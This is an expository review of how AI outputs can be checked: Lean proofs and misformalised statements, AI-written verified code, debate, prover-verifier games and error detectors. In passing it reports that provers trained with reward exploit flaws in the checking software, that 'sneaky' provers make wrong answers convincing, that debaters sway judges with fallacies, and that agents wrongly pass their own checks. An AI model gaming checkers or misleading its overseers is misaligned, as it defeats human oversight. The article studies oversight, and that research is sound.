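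The other 4% are refusals, so someone who uses the model with this checker gets a correct answer or none, however badly the training went. But the task is easy, since Euclid's algorithm finds both the divisor and the certificate every time. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to supply certificates where a simple checker exists, but somebody has to design such a checker for each new task. A proof assistant avoids that work because one kernel checks proofs about any subject, but somebody then has to write each question in the assistant's formal language.

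### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean makes some of these easy to write because it assigns values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For example, 2/0 equals 0 in Lean, and 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers also include 0, so a statement about "every natural number n" covers n = 0 even if the original was about positive integers.

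A misformalisation can make a theorem false or trivial. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, assumed that no number below N had a certain property. The property trivially held, so nothing could satisfy the assumptions. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so the kernel correctly accepts a proof that uses the contradiction.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such faults in five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks gave 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the software also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers for which the theorem fails. More than half of the 398 cases came from one set, ProverBench, where the most common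 fault was the use of axioms. If a file declares a theorem as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the theorem by citing the axiom.

These counts don't give an error rate, since several of the 13 versions are copies of the same problems and many warnings are false alarms. But the faults do affect test scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the provably faulty problems by hand. Two AI provers solved none of the 20 before the correction, because the statements could not be proved. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and the provers did worse on ProofNet, another of the five sets, after experts repaired its weakened statements. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) puts the leading provers above 90% on miniF2F, the most common set of olympiad problems. At that level, even a few impossible problems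 could account for a large share of the remaining failures.

Misformalisation is also common outside tests for AI. FormalConjectures is a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, most of them open problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection held 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had by then accepted 511 fixes for misformalisations, or about one for every seven statements. The share of faulty statements could be lower, if some needed several fixes, or higher, if some faults remain unnoticed. Faults in open problems can stay hidden for a long time because there is no known proof to compare them with. An AI prover called Aristotle solved problem 124 by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues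 write that nobody noticed the fault until the AI found a trivial proof.

Careful experts make these mistakes too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, into Lean by hand. They reviewed every translation and then asked two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of them, although the team had rated 36 of the 50 in the easiest group to translate.

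For another seven papers, the models found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption. One theorem has the logarithm of a quantity ℓ in an upper bound. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the inequality can't hold, so the paper needed to say that ℓ is at least 2. Almost all of these omissions were trivial to repair. A human reader would probably supply the missing assumption without thinking, but a formal statement has to include it. The models found no significant problem in the other 32 papers, and nobody has reported a further misformalisation since the team released the corrected set.

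Textbooks also leave out assumptions. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, used an AI coding agent to formalise part of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample will perform on new data. People planned the proofs and the agent wrote them, producing about 30,000 lines of Lean in about 500 hours of supervised work. The researchers had to state many conditions that textbooks take for granted. For instance, their Lean version of one inequality assumes that the average of g² log g² exists for the function g, a condition missing from the version in words. Unless somebody proves that this condition follows from the others, the Lean theorem covers fewer functions than the prose version appears to.

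AI translations that nobody has reviewed may be much worse. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the statements that had been proved were faithful to the original. To limit how much people have to check on their own platform, they have people review each project's main theorem, the definitions it depends on and a few important intermediate results. AI agents can add any other lemmas. An odd lemma does no harm, because the kernel still requires a complete proof of the main theorem.

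To help with the review, a separate AI translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original statement. A person then compares this translation with the original. In one example about products of whole numbers, the translation showed that the formal statement allowed n to be 0. People who can't read Lean can make this comparison, but they depend on the second translation being right. AI reviewers also raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known answers, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. This review is error detection, so a formal statement that passes it may still be wrong.

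### What Comparator checks and what it assumes

The kernel also can't protect a user from everything that happens outside it. A Lean file can run its own code while Lean processes it, so a malicious submission might alter a definition or interfere with the checking software. Some AI provers have had proofs accepted because of flaws in that software. Developers fixed the flaw that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe, but they expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find others whenever that increases the reward.

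Lean's Comparator checks proofs from a source the user doesn't trust. The user writes a challenge file containing the theorem, and the other party supplies a solution file containing a proof. Comparator processes both files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the results as data. It then checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. If the user turns on a second kernel, nanoda, a false proof can pass the logical check only if both kernels wrongly accept it.

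This guarantee holds only if the user can trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and hasn't compiled the solution beforehand, since doing so could have changed the challenge. The sandbox, operating system and hardware must also work correctly, and at least one of the kernels in use must be correct. Comparator can't check whether the challenge file states the theorem the user had in mind.

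Some challenges ask the prover to supply a definition as well as a proof, and these need another check. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, is true. The challenge asks for a statement S and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when S does. The user expects S to be "true" or "false", but the prover can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as S, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation tells users to have a person or another program check every solution to such a challenge.

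Lean runs a public leaderboard that uses Comparator to check submissions automatically. The 50 theorems from the *Annals* have been on it since 17 August 2026, and proofs of 40 of them had been accepted by 2 October. Browning and colleagues caution that the entrants did not compete on equal terms, because they used different amounts of computing power and human help, and some could read the original papers. Even so, AI systems can now write formal proofs of many recent research results, at least when a published proof exists. The accuracy of the statements therefore matters more, because a team that formalises hundreds of theorems has to check hundreds of statements.

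### OpenAI's results with and without Lean proofs

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presents ten results that an unreleased model found. According to OpenAI, each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reviews and notes on the ten chapters and found no confirmed error of substance in any of the main results.

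That finding is weaker than a full check of ten proofs. Some reviewers worked through lemmas and constants, others looked mainly at the structure of the argument, and three chapters had only one assessment each. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate three claims that readers may confuse: the formal statement proved in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript, and the claim about its importance in the announcement. The main results in the Lean files contain no placeholders, but people still have to compare each formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript, and that theorem with the announcement.

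A Lean proof does not show whether a paper gives other people proper credit. The reviewers of chapter 5, for example, thought its proofs were very likely correct but questioned how it described its originality, since some of the methods were already well known. Scientific American reported that many experts who read the paper were frustrated by its lack of academic rigour.

Chapter 8 is the clearest example of how a formal proof makes a gap in the written proof matter less. One reviewer asked for major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider the verification of that chapter incomplete, although nobody has found a mistake in it. If the Lean statement matches the printed theorem, the theorem is true even if the printed argument has a gap. Without a Lean proof, the same gap would put the theorem in doubt. Mathematicians would still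 want an argument they could follow, even with the Lean proof.

Human reviewers can also reject correct work. An early review of chapter 6 reported an error in a lemma about probabilities. The software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewers' objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but they withdrew it because the manuscript contained a different one.

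Later mathematics can also support a result. A subsequent paper proved stronger versions of two results in chapter 7 about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. If the definitions match and the new proof is valid, OpenAI's weaker conclusions follow from it. This support doesn't require anyone to read the original proof, but it depends on someone else choosing to work on the same problem.

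In October 2026, OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Manuscripts without formal proofs need the kind of review that the August results received, though 18 reports on ten results still left parts unchecked. For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, reviewers can concentrate on the statements and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

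### Bugs in formally verified software

A verified program has to work with an operating system and other software that nobody has verified. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers have to cooperate reliably. The systems' developers had proved them correct, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

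All of the bugs the researchers found were in the specifications, the developers' tools, or the code that connects a verified program to the operating system, according to a passage quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate, and found none. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the work, adds that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. The notes use the example of whether a system guarantees that it will carry out a request at most once. If the specification doesn't include that guarantee, a system that sometimes charges a customer twice can still pass verification.

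Fonseca and colleagues contrast the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the known bugs in unverified ones. Jones (2017), replying to Faria in the same discussion, objects that the right comparison is which method produces the most reliable software for the same effort, since developers who put as much effort into testing might also have removed most of the bugs. The study doesn't answer this. It does show that the proofs were effective in the part of the software they covered, and that engineers should direct their tests at the rest.

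Tests of compilers gave a similar result. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a computer, so a bug in the compiler can break a correct program. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random programs in the language C. Over three years, its developers reported more than 325 new compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert, which has a formal proof of correctness, had errors of this kind too, but in parts that the proof didn't cover.

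Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors in either. In the first test, the unverified compiler GCC mistranslated one program. In the second, GCC and another unverified compiler, Clang, also passed. Unverified compilers had evidently become much more reliable, perhaps partly because their developers had fixed the bugs that random testing found. But CompCert's proof also covers programs that a random generator would never produce.

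### AI-written verified code

AI systems can now write some of these proofs for software. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three verification systems. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's rate may be high partly because its automatic solver completes much of each proof. Newer models have appeared in the year since, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

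DafnyBench, an easier test, gives the AI 782 programs with their specifications, and the AI only has to fill in the hints that Dafny needs to complete each proof. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts a program as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model solved about 89%.

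AI systems succeed far less often when they also have to write the specification than when they are given one. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on 687 programming problems, with ten attempts at each, and 7.79% of the attempts succeeded from start to finish. The best previously published rate on those problems was 5.51%, from GPT-5.5, but the two systems had different budgets and procedures, so the gap doesn't show which is better.

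Vempaty and colleagues also show that counting the programs Dafny accepts can be misleading. They reproduced another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what must be true of the result. For these, Dafny had proved, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer would be right. The prompt caused this, because its example put the expected results in tests that Dafny assumes to be true without proof.

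Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. A postcondition can be useful without such a reference, because a programmer can state the whole requirement directly in the program, so the 94.7% figure is the clearer sign of a problem.

A postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, Dafny accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

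Their own system still has this problem, even though it requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified programs, depending on the problem set, failed tests that the system had not seen. If the tests and the software that ran them were correct, those programs had valid proofs that they met their specifications, but the specifications didn't fully capture the task.

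One way to find such specifications is to test them with Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. For the list above, the test would include 0 as a wrong answer for the largest number, and the weak postcondition would accept it. This exposes the fault before anyone relies on the proof, but only if the person choosing the wrong outputs thinks of one that the postcondition accepts.

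## Can people verify an answer they could not have produced?

Most answers from AI systems have no formal statement for a proof assistant to check, so a person has to decide whether to accept them, often without the time or knowledge to work out the answer alone. The theory of interactive proofs shows that a weak checker can sometimes do this reliably. A powerful prover makes a claim, and the checker asks questions that no prover can keep answering correctly if the claim is false. In the coin-flip test for whether two networks differ, the checker shuffles one of them and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are the same, the prover can only guess.

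In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that this method works for any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. A fast checker can verify the answer by questioning a powerful enough prover. For example, it can verify that 60 guests cannot be divided among three rooms without putting two who quarrel together, although nobody knows a way to write a short proof for every claim of this kind. The theorem assumes that the question is precisely defined and that the checker makes no mistakes, but human review often meets neither condition.

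### When the reviewer can make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to a fallible person who questions a language model. In their procedure, each passed check adds evidence until the total reaches a threshold, and a single failed check ends the review. The claim and any records it refers to stay fixed throughout. A question that only asks for clarification uses up one of the limited rounds without adding evidence, though it may help the person decide what to check next.

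The evidence that a passed check adds depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and let e be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every slip lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability at most

p = 1 − e(1 − q).

The evidence for a claim starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/p, where p is an upper limit on a false claim's chance of passing that check, and a failed check sets it to zero. The expected evidence for a false claim therefore never rises from one round to the next, like the money of a gambler whose bets are at best fair. A gambler who starts with €1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. So if the person accepts a claim only once the evidence reaches 20, the chance of accepting a false claim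 is at most 5%, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier rounds.

The bound for true claims also depends on a, the lowest chance that an honest model answers a fair question adequately. If a claim must pass K checks, and a and e stay the same throughout, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × e)^K. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. For some tasks, no number of checks keeps both error rates low enough.

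The theorems don't supply q, e or a. Somebody has to justify e for every course the conversation might take, including one in which the model arranges accurate answers so that the person is likely to misread them, so an average success rate from a study would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

### Checking a schedule with 20 requirements

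In their main example, an organiser checks a conference schedule by drawing requirements at random. Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each draw misses the conflict with probability 19/20, so n draws all miss it with probability 0.95^n. It takes 59 draws to bring that probability below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be better, since it takes about a third of the work and is certain to expose the conflict if the organiser makes no mistakes. Random draws do badly here because only one requirement can reveal the error and many draws repeat earlier ones. If the schedule broke five requirements, 11 draws would be enough.

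Suppose the answer came in a format where any error showed up in half of all possible checks, as in Freivalds' test. Five random checks would all miss an error with probability 1/32, or about 3.1%.

The table compares these reviews and adds an organiser who makes a mistake on 2% of checks. It assumes that the model always answers adequately and that every mistake does harm, either by letting the conflict through or by marking a requirement as failed when the schedule meets it.

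| Review | Checks | Bad schedule accepted, no slips | Bad schedule accepted, 2% slips | Good schedule accepted, 2% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from 20 requirements | 59 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 30% |
| Every requirement once | 20 | 0% | 2% | 67% |
| Format in which half of all checks reveal any error | 5 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 90% |

The better answer format shortens the review far more than greater care does. An organiser who sometimes slips needs 60 random checks to get back under 5%, and one who never slips still needs 59. With the better format, an organiser who slips one time in fifty needs only five. Greater care would still save many of the good schedules from rejection. Looking again at each failed check before rejecting a schedule would save most of them, provided the second look didn't repeat the first mistake, but it wouldn't shorten the review.

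Zhang and colleagues work through a schedule that is harder still. It has ten sessions and 100 requirements: one for each session, covering the availability of its speakers and room, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. They assume that the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, draws a random requirement in a fifth of the rounds and follows up suspicions in the rest. Reaching the 5% target then takes 1,663 passed checks. Drawing at random in every round reduces this to 332, still far more than the 100 checks needed to go through the whole list.

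A better layout can help people check ordinary timetables, even though these don't spread an error across half of all checks. For example, a chart with one row per speaker puts overlapping sessions next to each other, so the organiser can check a whole row at a glance.

### One large check or several small ones

Splitting a check into smaller parts can help even when one complete check would be enough to verify the answer, because people are more likely to slip on a long task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. They want at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a correct one. Multiplying the tables out correctly would reveal any error, but they assume that a person manages this only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass with probability 6.2%, which is above the 5% limit.

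Five rounds of Freivalds' test lower the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. Four rounds could accept too many wrong products, and six could reject too many correct ones. The test's advantage depends on how hard the full multiplication is for a person. If its mental load is half what was assumed, doing the full multiplication once meets both targets and accepts more correct products than five rounds of the test.

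Arguments in prose may be harder to split than arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

They also report simulations in which a second language model replaced the person and could accept, reject or challenge the first model's answers. In one, GPT-5.4-mini checked GPT-5.4's answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The answers it accepted without revision were right 97.6% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the rest. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and only 25.0% of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better checking GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepting 73.5% of the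 right first answers, but it also accepted 36.9% of the wrong ones.

When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of runs. The rate was 9.1% when they also told it that it faced a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. The checkers in these simulations chose what to ask and followed no threshold, so the results don't test the theorems. They do show that acceptance can be unreliable when a checker has no prescribed checks and the problems are too hard for it.

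### Debate between two AI systems

Prescribed checks are hard to design when correctness depends on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that theorems such as Shamir's are false for computations that consult a black box, a source of answers whose workings the checker can't inspect. Human judgement is such a source. The paper makes efficient checking possible again by adding a second AI that competes with the first, an idea called debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018.

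Suppose one AI drafts a 300-page contract and claims every clause is correct. Its opponent points to the clause it thinks is wrong, and a person reads only that clause. A capable opponent will pick a faulty clause if there is one, and otherwise any clause it picks will be correct. The same method works for a long argument. The first AI writes out every step, the opponent picks one, and the person judges whether it follows from the steps it relies on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work. The honest side also needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

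These guarantees require that a person could in principle have confirmed the reasoning by carefully examining all of it. Their soundness is also weaker than that of interactive proofs with a single prover, because the bound holds against anything the first AI does only if the second AI plays the honest strategy. People take part only in training. Once the system is in use, it accepts the first AI's answer unless the second objects, which makes it a form of error detection.

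A dishonest debater may also build a long argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find, even if the opponent knows the argument is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and later protocols try to reduce it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that the two AIs will always be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. They show that a single prover is enough for some tasks that depend on human judgement, if the result would stay the same with a small share of the judgements wrong. Suppose the result tolerates errors in 1% of the judgements. To change it, the prover must falsify more than 1%, and about 300 random checks will catch that with 95% probability, however many judgements there are. The prover must commit to the judgements before the checker draws the sample. Random checks work better here than for the schedule because a single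 error can't change the result. They can't replace a full review of a contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions, unless the task has some redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

### Experiments on debate

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. By 2024, researchers had found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review this work and cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

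In one set of experiments, people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of the public, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose the correct answer of the two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Groups of judges who combined their verdicts by weighted voting did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

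The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but individual judges still scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.2 answered 84.9% of the questions correctly before seeing a debate and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although the drop was not significant at the usual 5% level. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate improved people's answers to related questions that it hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily have happened by chance.

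*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from one side lowered it by 1.3%.

Debaters can also influence judges through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or wording that anchored the reader to information from earlier in the debate. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

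The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six AI judges and put none of them off, so a typical attempt might do less. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added a trick, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or the empty jargon, which is how debate is supposed to expose bad arguments. The study shows that people don't reliably see through such tricks on their own, but not whether an opponent's reply could undo the effect.

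All such methods may become less reliable as the systems producing the answers become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared debate with three other oversight games. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, debate had the highest success rate, but the rates for all four games fell as that system got stronger.

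### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Another approach is to train a single model to write work that a weaker reader can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems as either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" prover. It earned reward for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the researchers repeated the training over several rounds.

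As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's, so training to convince a checker also made wrong answers more convincing. Training a model only to get answers right made its solutions harder to check. Training it to be checkable as well made the gain in accuracy smaller, a tradeoff researchers now call the legibility tax.

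The verifier in this game learns its standards from examples, unlike the fixed checker that Amit and colleagues use for self-proving models, so it offers no guarantee that holds against every producer. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) also prove that when the prover sends only a single message, the strategies the game rewards need not form a valid proof system, and the game need not reward the strategies that do. They propose games in which the verifier can ask questions over several rounds.

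Using separate models to solve a problem and explain the solution may avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a fixed model solves the problem and a second model learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. The rewrite must stay faithful to the original, so a wrong solution should stay wrong but have a mistake that is easier to see. The researchers found no loss of accuracy, but they assessed legibility only informally and left tests with people for later. They also suggest that the earlier loss may have been partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

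### Quotations and citations

An answer about what a document says can come with an exact quotation. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the document, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of asking an AI where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds.

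The same kind of highlighting fails for another of their examples, a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. An AI that wrongly calls the review positive can highlight genuine praise, and the reader has to read the rest to find the mistake. A quotation works as a certificate only if one passage settles the question, so it can show that a contract contains a penalty clause but not that the contract lacks one.

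Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when an AI tool retrieves documents and cites them, readers can check what a source says, but not how the AI weighed conflicting sources or drew a new conclusion from them. They cite a 2025 study in which specialised legal tools of this kind produced false or unsupported material for between 17% and about a third of queries. A program can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but someone has to read a real one to see whether it supports the claim, and even if it does, the source may be wrong.

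### When explanations help

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Their standard for success is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, for example, a person can verify the answer by tracing the path, without solving the maze. If the path runs through a wall, the person can reject the explanation but still doesn't know whether the maze has a way out.

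Such explanations can make even a poor AI useful. In one of their examples, Avery classifies images with 80% accuracy and an AI with only 10%. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, Avery can accept those answers and classify the remaining 90% of images alone, for a combined accuracy of 10% + 80% × 90% = 82%. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI really reached its answer to be useful in this way. For example, a person can trace a path through a maze just as easily if the AI found it by luck.

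To support their thesis, Fok and Weld compiled a table of results for 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 tasks, the explanations didn't let people verify the answer, and the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. Many of these explanations listed the features that had most influenced the AI, such as which facts about a defendant had affected a prediction of reoffending. In all five tasks where people could verify the answer from the explanation, including mazes and trivia questions, the pair did better than either alone. The pair also did better than either alone in the other three tasks, but this happened even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the results were already known, so the table illustrates their thesis but doesn't independently test it.

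Explanations that people can't check may do harm, because they often increase trust whether or not the AI is right. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. The later experiments with one-sided advice are consistent with this, since a fluent argument for one answer did not make people more accurate.

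Debate is a partial counterexample to the thesis. Reading two opposing cases made the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment more accurate, even though neither case contained a certificate. Reading the objections to a claim may help people judge it even if they can't verify it. But the result falls short of Fok and Weld's standard, because several AI models answered the questions far better on their own than the judges did.

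People may also rely less on wrong answers if the procedure makes them think first. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing, such as asking people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. In an exploratory 2025 study on graduate admissions, people made better decisions when an interface had them discuss the case with a language model. Both methods make people more likely to notice a fault, though neither gives them a way to confirm an answer.

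## How well do methods that search finished outputs for errors work?

When an answer comes without a certificate, the usual safeguard is to look for mistakes in it. AI systems now do much of this checking on their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for terminal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Ten agents each attempted all 89 tasks in the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark three times.

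Three language models read the record of each run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official grader on it to find out whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of cases, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. They detected 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence, since only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. On average, about 32 in 100 first solutions were correct, and the checks passed about 29 of those and about 26 of the 68 wrong ones.

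Many errors got through because the agents chose their own tests. In one task, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. The script misread the database's address, and the agent found the mistake by running the script on a realistic address. Confirming that the script existed would not have revealed the mistake, but the study counts even a check that narrow as a pass.

More capable agents did not detect a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 got 49.2% of its first solutions right and detected 49.6% of the wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got 12.0% right and detected 69.8% of the wrong ones. A strong model's errors are probably harder to find, so the small model isn't necessarily the better checker. GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors it detected, while Qwen3.5-9B fixed 24%. Across all ten agents, accuracy rose from 31.9% for the first solution to 57.3% at the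 end of the run.

### Four kinds of detector and the errors they miss

Suppose a bridge opened in 1934, but a model says it opened in 1932 because a widely copied web page gives that year. The main kinds of detector check for different signs, and all of them could miss this error.

A critic, or judge, is a second model that reads an answer and reports any errors. It can detect conflicts between the answer and what it has learned or can work out, but it will find no conflict if both models learned the same error from the same web page. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models judging other models' answers overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

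Judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, such acceptances made up about 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes. Some judges invent evidence for accepting. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed the page numbers in legal citations and asked GPT-5 whether the cited page supported the claim. In the failures the paper prints, GPT-5 accepted the wrong page and described specific supporting text that was not on it.

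A step scorer judges each step of a solution separately, so it can find a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent of this kind, which judged 18 of 21 proofs correctly. The agent could make mistakes by oversimplifying how a theorem it had found on the web applied to the proof. Step scoring also has trouble with a false premise that every later step handles correctly. For example, if a solution calculates a bridge's age from 1932 and that year is wrong, the subtraction can still be correct.

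Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. A model that is guessing will probably give several different years, but one that has learned the wrong year will give 1932 every time. Related detectors use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, its stated confidence, or its internal activity. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such detectors on 17 datasets. Their performance depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers, and detectors that used stated confidence were especially variable. Access to a model's internal activity raised the best achievable scores but didn't reliably improve results.

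The last kind of detector is the model itself, rereading its own answer. It can catch a slip that it doesn't repeat on the second reading, but rereading doesn't correct the mistaken assumptions behind its answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) cites earlier studies in which asking models to reconsider without outside feedback failed to improve their accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The terminal agents had an advantage because they could run their programs and see the results.

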